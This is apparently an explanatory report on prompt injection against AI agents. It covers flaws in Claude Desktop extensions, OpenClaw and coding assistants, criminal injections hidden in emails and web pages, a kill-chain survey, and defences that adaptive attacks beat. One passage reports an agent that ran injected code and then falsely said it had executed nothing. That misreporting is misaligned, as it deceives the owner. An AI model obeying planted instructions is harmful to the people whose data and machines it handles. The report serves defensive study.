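Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks it commits to defending against. In statements quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the company described the MCP feature as a local development tool. It said that users choose which servers to install and what those servers may do, and that a victim must have deliberately installed these tools "and granted permission to run them without prompts".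 Anthropic advised the same caution as with any third-party software.

The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*, based on LayerX's account, attributes a different reason to Anthropic: a fix would have limited Claude's freedom to combine tools and made it less useful. In its own published statements, Anthropic instead cites the user's choices.

LayerX reported that no request for confirmation appeared, and Anthropic replied that the user must have turned such requests off. Both can be true. A user who lets a command tool run without confirmation may be thinking only of commands that follow from their own requests, but the permission covers the tool, so it also covers commands that come from someone else's calendar event.

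The comparison with third-party software is weaker. Caution when installing software protects people from malicious programs, but the extension in this case was not malicious. An owner could have checked every line of its code and still been vulnerable, because the harmful instructions arrived later in an invitation.

LayerX's principal security researcher, Roy Paz, answered that AI tools need deep access to be productive, but their makers don't accept responsibility when someone abuses that access. He called for a "shared responsibility" model that would state who secures which layer. He also argued that Anthropic's design was worse than its competitors'. In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), Paz said he had tested Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas browser and Perplexity's Comet. He said all three asked for permission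 before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. His colleague Eyal Arazi added that breaking into a browser agent doesn't give an attacker access to the computer's files.

Zenity's work on Comet contradicts both points. Comet's agent opened local files after its user had asked it only to accept a meeting, and any warning came too late. LayerX's claim about what an attacker gains is better supported, since the Comet attack read files and the Claude attack ran programs.

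### Was it a zero-click attack?

LayerX called this attack "zero-click" too, although the user had to ask for something first, as with EchoLeak. According to Geordie AI, Claude Desktop can't run code when first installed, and its calendar connection is off by default. The user had to turn on the calendar connection, install a command tool separately, grant permissions to both, and then ask Claude to act on the events. The user didn't have to click on anything from the attacker, so the label is defensible in a narrow sense, but it wrongly suggests that every user of the app was exposed.

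The label also affects the severity score. CVSS, the standard used for these scores, includes a value for whether the victim has to take part, and a score of 10 is possible only if they don't. *Claude Desktop Extensions Zero-Click RCE* (2026), a third-party advisory, also assumes they don't. Under version 3 of the standard, changing this value alone lowers the score from 10.0 to 9.6. If the assessor also decides that the harm stays within the component that had the flaw, the score is 8.8. Geordie AI suggests 7.6 to 8.0, partly because of the setup the attack needs. That is probably too low, because under version 3.1 of the scoring rules, assessors should assume that the software is already in the vulnerable configuration. The flaw was serious on any of these figures, but they don't reflect how few people may have had the necessary combination of tools.

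The user's request differed from those in most of the data thefts. Asking Claude to take care of one's events is close to asking it to do what the events say, unlike asking for a summary of one's mail. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents such as OpenClaw with planted instructions, includes an even clearer example, in which the user asks the agent to complete the items in a to-do file in order and the attacker has written one of them.

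In cases like these, the right response depends on who wrote the calendar event, and the model may have little reliable information about that. A better understanding of the request would therefore not be enough. If the owner had put a reminder to run a backup program in their own calendar, the agent should run it, but the same words from a stranger should have no effect. LayerX wrote that calendar data should never go to a local command tool without explicit consent, given at least once. The owner in this example would then have to answer one extra question.

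### What has changed since February

Anthropic has kept the basic design. In July 2026, its documentation page *Desktop extensions* still stated that extensions run locally with the user's permissions. In December 2026, an Anthropic help page still offered one-click installation and described controls for company administrators, but didn't mention a sandbox. These pages don't show whether a current Claude model would still follow the instructions in the event, and newer models resist injection better than older ones.

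Anthropic has built a stricter, somewhat less convenient arrangement in another of its products. According to its documentation, local connectors in that product run in a sandbox with limited network access, and the user must approve each use of a custom connector's tools unless they change the setting.

In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described how a malicious browser extension could make Claude Desktop run code through Dispatch, a feature for sending it work from a phone or browser. This fault differs from the one in the calendar attack because the attacker controlled software in the victim's browser and did not need to plant text for the agent to read. In both attacks, something with few privileges could direct an agent with many. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other features let the web control an agent on the computer in the same way.

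### OpenClaw

OpenClaw receives messages from several chat services, reads web pages and runs commands on its owner's machine. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) found that OpenClaw usually has the same privileges as the person running it and that its main session has no sandbox by default. It can also edit its own code and settings, so an injected instruction could in theory make it switch off its own security features.

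Reports about OpenClaw's security often group together faults that need different fixes. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, investigated four cases from early 2026. By its account, only one, the web page case, involved a stranger's text that the agent came across while working for its owner (MITRE, 2026).

| Case | How the attacker got in | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
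| Control panels, 25 January | Hundreds of owners had left them open to the internet | Exposed server |
| Poisoned skill, 26 January | The owner installed an add-on that contained a hidden prompt | Malicious add-on |
| Crafted link, 1 February | The owner clicked a link that let the attacker change the agent's settings | Software bug (CVE-2026-25253) |
| Web page, 3 February | The agent read a page that contained instructions | Indirect prompt injection |

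The security firm HiddenLayer showed that text on a web page could lead OpenClaw to run a script without its owner's approval. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* explains that the attack added the attacker's instructions to a file OpenClaw uses for its standing orders, so the effect lasted beyond the task. The agent then waited for further commands from the attacker's server. Closing an exposed control panel or patching the link bug would not have stopped this attack.

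In February 2026, a researcher who publishes as veganmosfet reported that incoming email could also lead OpenClaw to run code. OpenClaw was passing the email to the model with the label for the user's own words, and *BrokenClaw Part 1* (veganmosfet, 2026) asked the project to use the tool label instead. In March, the researcher tried an email that the agent fetched through a tool, and *BrokenClaw Part 3* (veganmosfet, 2026) reported that the code ran again. It ran despite warnings in the context of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose reply then falsely stated that it had not executed anything. The tool label may still reduce the risk, but it did not prevent this attack.

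The same model, Opus 4.6, did far better in a public contest. Fernando Irarrázaval invited anyone to email his OpenClaw assistant and try to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails. Irarrázaval (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that the secret never leaked. His only special protection was a short list of rules telling the agent never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run code or send data out in response to an email.

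These results are compatible, because the attackers worked under different conditions. Irarrázaval had told the assistant not to answer emails, so most contestants couldn't see how close they had come. After about 500 emails, the assistant noted in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise. When it handled emails in batches, a few obvious attacks made it more suspicious of the rest, and Irarrázaval then gave each email a fresh context. A real victim's assistant would have less warning. A careful attacker can also rehearse on their own copy of OpenClaw, much as Zenity's researchers did with Comet. The contest is good evidence that casual attempts against a strong model mostly fail, but much weaker evidence about attackers who have rehearsed.

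Part of OpenClaw's exposure came from ordinary mistakes in handling data. The security company Imperva found that OpenClaw put the names in contact cards and the details of location pins directly into the model's prompt, so an attacker could hide instructions in them. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that version 2026.4.23 fixed this. The agent still has to read the messages themselves, which can also contain an attacker's instructions.

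Other studies tested whether OpenClaw obeys planted text but did not show that it would run commands. In *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a web page made the agent print a harmless phrase instead of doing what its user had asked. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites an audit in which the agent scored only 57 per cent for robustness against injection. These results make code execution plausible, but a model that prints a harmless phrase might still refuse to run a suspicious program.

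OpenClaw's developers don't treat prompt injection as a bug to fix. According to the researcher veganmosfet, the project's security policy excludes it, the sandbox is optional, and the installer warns users about the risks. Veganmosfet accepted that the software had behaved as designed and documented.

### Coding assistants

Programmers routinely ask coding assistants to work with material from strangers, such as public code, bug reports and proposed changes. These assistants also need to run commands to build and test software, so their normal use combines untrusted content with high-risk actions.

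*Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (Udinmwen, July 2026) reports an attack on Claude Code through a public GitHub repository. The repository contained no malicious code, so scanning it for malware would have found nothing. While trying to fix an error, Claude Code ran the attackers' commands, which gave them remote control of the machine.

Weeks later the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run an attacker's code after a user asked it only to summarise a web page. The attack worked in up to 80 per cent of his attempts, according to Constantin (2026) in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*. He used the Opus 5 model in Auto Mode, which automatically checks each action and had been the default since mid-August. The model refused to run a program that the site supplied, but the attacker's code ran anyway. Anthropic told Rehberger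 that the behaviour was working as designed.

Rehberger's result is consistent with Anthropic's commissioned test, in which every injection attempt against Claude Code failed. Other people chose the scenarios for that test, and he was free to look for one they had missed. His figure is best read as the success rate of one well-prepared attack. The test suggests that most attacks are less effective.

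### Whose job is the boundary?

An extension that runs commands cannot easily stop these attacks because, like any tool, it receives a call with no record of whose words led to it. Its developer could make it refuse certain dangerous commands, but the owner may want to run some of them, such as a command that installs a program.

The model often refuses to follow instructions in inbound content, but results range from no leaks in 6,000 emails to obeying a web page in up to four out of five attempts. An owner can't tell in advance which kind of attack will arrive.

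Anthropic places most of the responsibility on the user. Its spokesperson told CSO Online that the user's configuration choices and the computer's existing security controls define the security boundary. Roy Ben Alta, head of the AI company Oakie.ai, largely agreed. He said that nobody can "fix" agents' ability to chain actions together, since that is their purpose, and that companies should control which extensions their staff use. Geordie AI thought Anthropic's position deserved consideration but saw a gap in it. Users who are responsible for the configuration need to see which combinations of tools are dangerous, and Anthropic gave them little help with that. Someone might add a calendar and, months later, a command tool, each for a good reason, without deciding to let strangers' invitations reach the command line.

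That leaves the host application, which connects the model to its tools. It can detect that text came in through the calendar and that the next call goes to a command tool, so it can ask the user first or refuse the call. Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, blamed the missing confirmation step and pointed out that Anthropic had already built sandboxing for Claude Code. Steven Eric Fisher, a former director of cybersecurity at Walmart, was more sympathetic to Anthropic, saying that vendors can only improvise without a common standard for what agents may do.

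The host application is best placed to do this job, because only it can track both where the text came from and where it is going. The job would still be hard. Geordie AI warns that strict separation would break legitimate tasks that require an agent to act on outside information, and in a long conversation almost every command comes after some outside text. Anthropic's current controls don't attempt it. On its business plans, an administrator can turn on an allowlist that, according to Anthropic, determines which extensions employees may use. The allowlist permits or blocks each extension separately, so a company worried about combining calendars with command tools has to give up one of them.

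## Are criminals using these attacks?

Criminals have begun putting instructions for AI assistants into real emails, and some sell tools for doing this. There is very little public evidence that a personal AI agent has followed these instructions, and even less that anyone has lost money as a result.

News reports often mix up four kinds of evidence. Laboratory demonstrations, such as the thefts from Copilot, Gemini and Superhuman, show that an attack can work, and researchers have published dozens of them. Injections in real emails or on real web pages show that somebody is trying, and security firms now report these regularly. The third kind is an agent obeying a criminal's injection outside a test, which would show that an attempt had succeeded, and the fourth is a victim's loss, which would show that the attack did harm. There are only a few claims of either, and most are unconfirmed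 or turn out to describe something else.

### Most injections in real email target security filters

Many email security products use language models to judge messages, so criminals hide text in emails to influence those models. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email from September 2025 that posed as a Booking.com invoice. Its hidden text told AI models to classify the message as harmless. In May 2026, a researcher at the email security company Sublime Security told IT Brew that the company had found a few dozen unique messages with hidden text for AI filters in one week, but had not seen the trick work. A month later, Sublime Security's *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* reported that almost all of the injections the company saw in real use targeted AI security tools.

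An injection of this kind is meant to get a bad email delivered, not to make a personal agent do something, so figures for "prompt injection in email" may reveal little about attacks on personal agents. Sources also define terms differently. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls an attack on an agent "direct" injection and an attack on a filter "indirect" injection. Most researchers would call both indirect, because a third party plants the text either way.

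Hidden text does not always contain instructions for an AI. Microsoft (2026) observed a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters solely to get past email filters, although the technique is best known from prompt injection research.

### The October 2026 emails

In July 2025, the security company Barracuda reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails (*Threat Spotlight*, 2025). On 7 October 2026, it described a campaign that targeted the recipient and the recipient's assistant with the same message. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the sample looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass sender-reputation checks. It carried a password-protected attachment that would lead to stolen login details or malware. If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden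 text could make the assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent in its summary.

This attack would work even on an assistant that can only summarise, because it exploits the owner's trust in the summary. Taking away the assistant's power to send or delete would not prevent it. Barracuda gave a similar example involving an invoice, in which hidden text told the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino does not report that any assistant complied.

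Sublime Security saw a different attempt on 22 October. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes emails sent mainly to financial controllers, with invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The senders posed as the target organisation's chief executive or co-founder, invented an earlier email conversation and offered a 10 per cent discount that would soon expire. The emails also contained hidden instructions for any AI agent to forward the email and its invoice to an address at the target's own company that appeared to belong to accounts payable.

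That request is modest compared with the thefts researchers have demonstrated. The agent would not need to pay anything or reveal a secret, and the forwarded message would stay inside the company, so a rule against sending data to outsiders would not block it. A colleague in accounts payable might trust the invoice more because it came from the financial controller's mailbox.

Sublime tested the emails on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and advised the user to report it. Trent doesn't report that any model forwarded the message, or name any company whose agent forwarded it or that paid the invoice. The emails show what the criminals wanted an agent to do, but there is no evidence that they succeeded.

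Ordinary invoice fraud is far more common than these attacks. Microsoft (2026) described a single campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated chief executives and asked accounts departments for nearly $50,000. The campaign also used an invented email conversation and a fake invoice, but it was aimed at people rather than AI agents. Adding invisible text to such an email takes almost no effort, so criminals may include it even if they expect it to fail nearly every time.

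### Injection tools for sale

In late July 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported that criminals were advertising injection tools on closed forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* lists generators for emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Sellers also planned to put instructions in online advertisements, which an agent would read when it opened a page. The calendar tool produced an invitation that appeared in the victim's calendar before the victim accepted it, as in the attacks on Gemini. The invitation contained instructions for the agent to upload data and then delete those instructions.

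An advertisement is weak evidence that a tool works, since sellers exaggerate. Proofpoint doubted whether an agent would act on the text in one of the PDF files. It considered the tools experimental and wrote that criminals had changed their methods less than many security managers expected, probably because deceiving people still worked so well. It added that most reporting on injection came from researchers, not from observed attacks. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) likewise reported in August that nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation.

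Proofpoint could point to one concrete case on the web, from *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A scam page contained instructions meant to make an AI system for reviewing advertisements approve the page. This was another attack on a company's checking system, not on anyone's personal agent.

### What Google found on the open web

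Google published a broader measurement in April 2026. It searched Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. Google first looked for phrases common in known injections. It then used its Gemini model to classify each passage by its purpose and by whether it was out of place on its page, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection.

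The real injections were mostly pranks, requests to add context to a summary, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site directed agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and Google found them much cruder than the attacks researchers had published in 2025. Several sites contained instructions for assistants to delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google thought these were unlikely to work.

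Malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the totals, so the increase could be a handful of pages. Google's results support the conclusion that people are experimenting and a few of them mean harm. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered Google's study and one that the security company Forcepoint released the same week, went further and described the web as filling up with traps for AI agents.

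The search would have missed attacks with unusual wording, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. It also contains no private email or calendars, where a stranger can most easily reach a particular person's agent. Google expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more and attackers can use AI to automate their work. The October emails are consistent with that forecast.

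### Has an agent obeyed, and has anyone lost money?

The most direct claim of harm is in the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the security company Zscaler documented two active campaigns in which hidden text on websites led agents to make unauthorised payments, causing financial losses. If this is true, agents have obeyed hidden instructions and caused losses outside the laboratory. However, an AI wrote the entry's summary from press coverage, and the summary names no victim, agent or amount. The entry therefore doesn't establish a confirmed case, though it is a reason to look for one.

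A better-documented loss occurred in November 2024, when someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over about $47,000. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real-world financial impact of such attacks. But Freysa was a public game in which players paid to send messages and tried to win the money. The winner wrote to the agent directly, so this was direct injection, and no owner was using the agent for everyday work.

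Brodt and colleagues also cite AIXBT, an AI agent that lost about $100,000 in cryptocurrency in March 2025, as an example of financial harm from injection. But according to the headline of one news report they reference, the thief had gained access to the agent's dashboard, which would make this an ordinary break-in rather than an injection. They did not include it in the cases they analysed.

### The Promptware Kill Chain survey

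In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (January 2026), Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 studies and incidents dated from February 2023 to January 2026. Almost all were research demonstrations, so the survey shows how the known attacks have developed but can't show how often criminals use them. A "kill chain" is a description of an intrusion as a series of stages, each of which gives defenders a chance to interrupt it. The survey uses seven:

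- **Initial access:** the attacker's text enters the model's context.
- **Privilege escalation:** the text gets the model to do something that its training or its instructions forbid.
- **Reconnaissance:** the model finds out which files, tools and accounts it can reach.
- **Persistence:** the instructions survive beyond one response, in the agent's saved memory or in a stored email or document.
- **Command and control:** the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
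- **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other agents, applications or people.
- **Actions on objective:** the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as stealing data, paying money or running code.

Attackers can skip or combine stages, and no attack in the survey went through more than five. The paper gives different totals for attacks that reached at least four stages: at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction, and 22 when the rows of its table by period are added up.

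| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 |

Counting the individual cases in the paper's main table also gives 22. The 15 in the introduction matches the total for the most recent period alone. The 21 in the abstract may come from an error elsewhere in the text, which lists two five-stage attacks in 2024 instead of three.

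How the researchers define a stage matters more than this discrepancy. They count four stages in EchoLeak, including persistence and privilege escalation. They count persistence because the attacker's email stays in the mailbox, where Copilot can find it again, and privilege escalation because Copilot automatically mixes outside email with internal documents. EchoLeak would have only two stages if persistence meant changing an agent's memory and privilege escalation meant overcoming a model's refusal. If stored emails and documents did not count as persistence, five of the 22 attacks would drop to three stages.

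The survey's finding that later attacks pass through more stages depends mostly on the contrast with 2023, which has only three cases. The share of attacks reaching four or more stages rose from 58 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in the last period, but if two more of the twelve attacks from 2024 had reached four stages, the 2024 share would have been the higher one. Researchers also have a reason to publish attacks more elaborate than earlier ones. Criminals have no reason to add unnecessary stages, and the October invoice emails asked for just one message to be forwarded.

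The change in targets is clearer. None of the 15 cases from 2023 and 2024 involved a coding assistant, but seven of the 21 later cases did. Brodt and colleagues attribute this to the assistants' ability to run code and their access to passwords and other credentials.

### Why nobody has a reliable count

Much of what is known about injections in real email comes from companies that sell protection against them. Sublime Security, for example, lists its reports of attacks on the same page that advertises its product. These companies have a reason to publicise every new sample, but that doesn't mean they invent them. They could even be undercounting, because each company sees mainly its own customers' mail and finds only the injections its software recognises.

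An email security company can also see a message arrive but not what an agent later does with it. The agent's maker may have a record of the tool calls, and a bank may learn of a fraudulent payment. Someone would have to connect the message, the tool calls and the payment to confirm that an injection caused a loss.

The CVE catalogue doesn't fill this gap, because it lists flaws in products rather than counting attacks. It also omits many flaws. Brodt and colleagues give CVE numbers for only three of their 36 cases (EchoLeak and flaws in the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot), although some of the others may have one. A company can fix an online service without asking customers to install anything, so it has less need to publish an entry. Some developers, as in the Claude Desktop and OpenClaw cases, don't consider vulnerability to these attacks a flaw.

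Victims may not know that an agent was involved, because its reply can look harmless, as it did in Miggo's attack on Gemini. An agent that forwards a message on a criminal's instructions sends it from the owner's account in the normal way, with a valid login. If an agent had forwarded one of the October invoices and the company had paid it, the company would probably have reported it as ordinary invoice fraud.

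## Can a model or a filter learn to ignore instructions hidden in content?

Developers have tried to stop models from following instructions hidden in content by changing the prompt, training the model differently, and having a second model screen what the first one reads. In their own tests, these methods often cut the attack success rate to one or two per cent. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed that many of those tests had been too easy. They got past all 12 defences they examined, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The newest models are much harder to fool than the ones in that study, but their developers' tests can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried yet.

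### Changing the prompt

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2024, marks text that came from a stranger. The software might put an unusual delimiter before and after an email, or insert a rare character between all of its words. The system prompt then tells the model never to follow instructions in marked text. An advantage of marking every word is that the signal continues through a long message and a stranger can't cancel it by faking the closing delimiter. Nasr and colleagues describe the version they tested as marking the trusted text instead.

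Prompt sandwiching puts the owner's request both before and after the untrusted text. This takes advantage of some models' tendency, which Laddha and colleagues measured, to follow the later of two conflicting instructions.

Both methods are easy to add and work with any model, including one that the agent's maker rents from another company and can't retrain. But they don't change the model itself, so it can still ignore a mark or a repeated request, just as it can ignore a role label.

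### Training the model to prefer the owner's instructions

StruQ, short for "structured queries", changes both the input format and the model. Chen and colleagues, who published it in 2024, reserved special tokens to mark where the instruction ends and the data begins. The software deletes those tokens from untrusted content, so an email can't contain a real boundary marker. The researchers then trained the model on examples in which the data included an extra instruction and the correct answer was a response to the original instruction alone.

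SecAlign, a later method from an overlapping group, also shows the model what it should avoid. Each training example contains an injected instruction and two possible answers, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys the injection. Training adjusts the model to increase

log σ(β[Δ_good − Δ_bad])

Here Δ_good is how much training has raised the log-probability of the good answer, and Δ_bad is the same quantity for the bad answer. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training responds to the difference. The expression grows when the good answer becomes more likely or the bad one less likely, so the model learns both to do the task and not to obey the injection.

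Meta SecAlign, a 2025 version trained for use in agents, had an attack success rate of 2 per cent on a standard set of attacks. But training makes a model more likely to ignore injected instructions without guaranteeing that it will. The model has learned from the injections in its training examples, and an attacker can write one that doesn't resemble them.

### Screening what comes in

A detector is a separate classifier that reads an email or web page before the agent does, or checks the agent's output afterwards. It scores the text, and the software blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Nasr and colleagues tested three detectors, from Protect AI, Meta (PromptGuard) and the PIGuard project. Each is a small language model trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The team also tested Model Armor, a Google product whose workings are not public.

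Lowering a detector's threshold can catch more attacks, but it also blocks more legitimate mail. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 90 per cent of injections while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of ordinary messages. For every 10,000 emails, it would flag about one hostile message and 100 legitimate ones. People who get that many false alarms tend to stop checking the alerts, and an agent that silently skips flagged messages will miss some that its owner needed.

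Other defences detect an injection more by its effect than by its wording. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while giving it the incoming text. If the model fails, the text has probably distracted it, so the software rejects the text. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the owner's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from untrusted text the tools returned, since the second run didn't include the owner's request.

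### How AgentDojo scores an attack

Many studies of these defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel-booking service and a bank, with tools for each. Its 97 user tasks are everyday jobs such as rescheduling a meeting or paying a bill. Each of these four environments also has several attacker goals, such as deleting a file from the user's cloud drive. Pairing every task with every attacker goal in the same environment produces 629 test cases.

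In each case the software puts the attacker's text into something the agent will read while doing the job, such as an email or the description of a bank transaction. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts. The run counts towards utility, the share of legitimate tasks completed, if the agent paid the bill, and towards the attack success rate if it deleted the file. An agent can do both in one run, and its owner might then notice nothing wrong.

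The benchmark has to measure both utility and attack success rate, because an agent that refused to open any email would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Researchers usually report utility with and without an attack, since some defences stop the harmful action only by making the agent abandon its task.

AgentDojo comes with ready-made attack texts. Using only those makes it a static benchmark, because the attacks were fixed before anyone examined the defence. But researchers can also add their own attacks, so Nasr and colleagues could use the same tasks with an attacker who adapts to the defence.

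### What happened when the attacker could adapt

Computer security researchers normally judge a defence by how well it withstands a skilled attacker who knows its design. Nasr and colleagues argue that language model researchers had dropped this practice and mostly tested their defences against old attacks, or against automated ones that took no account of the defence.

The researchers used four families of attack. Gradient-based methods use the model's own internal calculations to guide changes to the text. In reinforcement learning, a second model proposes texts and learns from the results. Search methods keep the most promising texts and vary them. The fourth family was attacks written by people, more than 500 of whom entered an online contest. For each defence, the researchers chose the family they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand to make sure none came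 from a flaw in the scoring.

Ten of the 12 defences deal with prompt injection. The table gives the results of the automated attacks on them.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the owner's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
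| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Dummy task with a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching. The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The attacks beat RPO in 98 per cent of cases and Circuit Breakers in 100 per cent.

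The successful texts help explain why. Sandwiching reminds the model of the owner's task, but the attacker could make the harmful action look like a necessary part of that task, much as Comet's agent treated opening files as a step towards accepting a meeting. The attacks on the trained models mostly imitated the tone of a system prompt, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a model judges who is speaking largely from how the text sounds. Many of the texts that got past detectors read like dull office notes, and a detector strict enough to block them would also block many real ones.

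MELON's weakness, by contrast, is its assumption that an injection will have the same effect in both runs. The researchers found texts whose effect differed between the runs, even before they told the attacker anything about the defence.

The 95 per cent for spotlighting is roughly the success rate of a patient, well-equipped attacker after many revisions, and the 1 per cent is the rate for an old text used without revision, so neither is the chance that the next hostile email will work. The researchers gave their attacks a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their search attack also received the detector's confidence score after each try. A criminal who emails a stranger's agent gets no such score, although anyone can download most of these detectors and practise against them.

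The figures also don't rank the defences, because the researchers followed each original paper's own test where they could. For StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase. For DataSentinel, the attack changed a request to judge a text's mood into one to identify spam. These tests show that the attacker gained control of the output, but stealing a mailbox takes several tool calls and gives the model more chances to refuse. The contestants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching, but these totals depend on how many people attacked each defence.

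Human contestants still did better than the automated attacks. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search method succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them. A developer who runs only automated tests may therefore miss attacks that a large group of people would find.

### What a hundred attempts add

Anthropic quickly took up the criticism in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 report on the model's safety tests. The company cited the paper by Nasr and colleagues, warned against relying on static benchmarks, and gave attack success rates for one attempt and for many.

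Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests that attract thousands of skilled attackers. It selected attacks from these contests that had worked on several models, then measured how often at least one succeeded in one, ten or 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates for Opus 4.5 as 4.7, 33.6 and 63 per cent. Some rival models reached 92 per cent. Gray Swan scored indirect injection both on its own and combined with direct injection and jailbreaking, so these figures may include attacks by a dishonest user as well as by a stranger.

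If each attempt independently had a 4.7 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or about 38 per cent, which is close to the measured 33.6 per cent. In 100 attempts it would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent, which is far above the measured 63 per cent.

The gap suggests that some cases are much easier to attack than others. A simple model fits all three measurements. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5 per cent chance of success in 63 per cent of cases, and that no attempt works in the rest. The success rate would then be 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 34 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after 100. Further attempts add almost nothing once the attacker has broken nearly all of the easy cases.

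Real cases are unlikely to divide so neatly. A case with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being broken per attempt would survive 100 attempts about nine times out of ten, so the unbroken 37 per cent may include some that are only very hard to break. Similarity among the attempts could also explain part of the gap. Either way, the average of 4.7 per cent describes the risk for hardly any owner. At least one of 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed against an owner whose agent and habits match an easy case, while an owner in a hard case might be safe from all of them, and owners can't tell which group they are in.

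The tests of coding agents show the same pattern more sharply. Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and lessons from human attackers, and allowed it up to 200 attempts. "Thinking" in the table means the model wrote out its reasoning before acting. The last column is calculated from the single-attempt rate.

| Model, in coding | One attempt | 200 attempts | 200 attempts if independent |
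|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, with thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, without | 0.7% | 17.5% | 75% |
| Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% | Nearly 100% |
| Sonnet 4.5, without | 29.9% | 87.5% | Nearly 100% |

Shade revises its attacks after each failure, which should push the results above the last column. They are well below it, so the cases must differ a great deal in how easy they are to attack. Even for Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on, where almost one attempt in five succeeded, all 200 attempts failed in 30 per cent of cases.

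The number of cases may be small. All the 200-attempt results for coding are multiples of 2.5 per cent, as they would be with 40 scenarios. In a parallel test, Shade attacked models that operate a computer through its screen, and the 200-attempt results were 0, 14.3, 28.6, 85.7 and 92.9 per cent. These are all multiples of one-fourteenth, so there may have been only 14 scenarios. If so, a single scenario would explain why Sonnet 4.5, after 200 attempts, did slightly worse with Anthropic's extra safeguards than without them (92.9 against 85.7 per cent).

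An attack success rate of zero also depends on the attacks tested. Opus 4.5 with thinking resisted every attack in the computer-use test, and Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy and that it needed stronger attacks. According to VentureBeat, attacks on the next version, Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time after one attempt and 78.6 per cent after 200 in computer use with thinking, although none succeeded in coding. It seems unlikely that Anthropic had made the model so much worse in the less than three months between releases. A harder test is a more plausible explanation, in which case the earlier zero mostly reflected the attacks Anthropic had available.

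### The newest models

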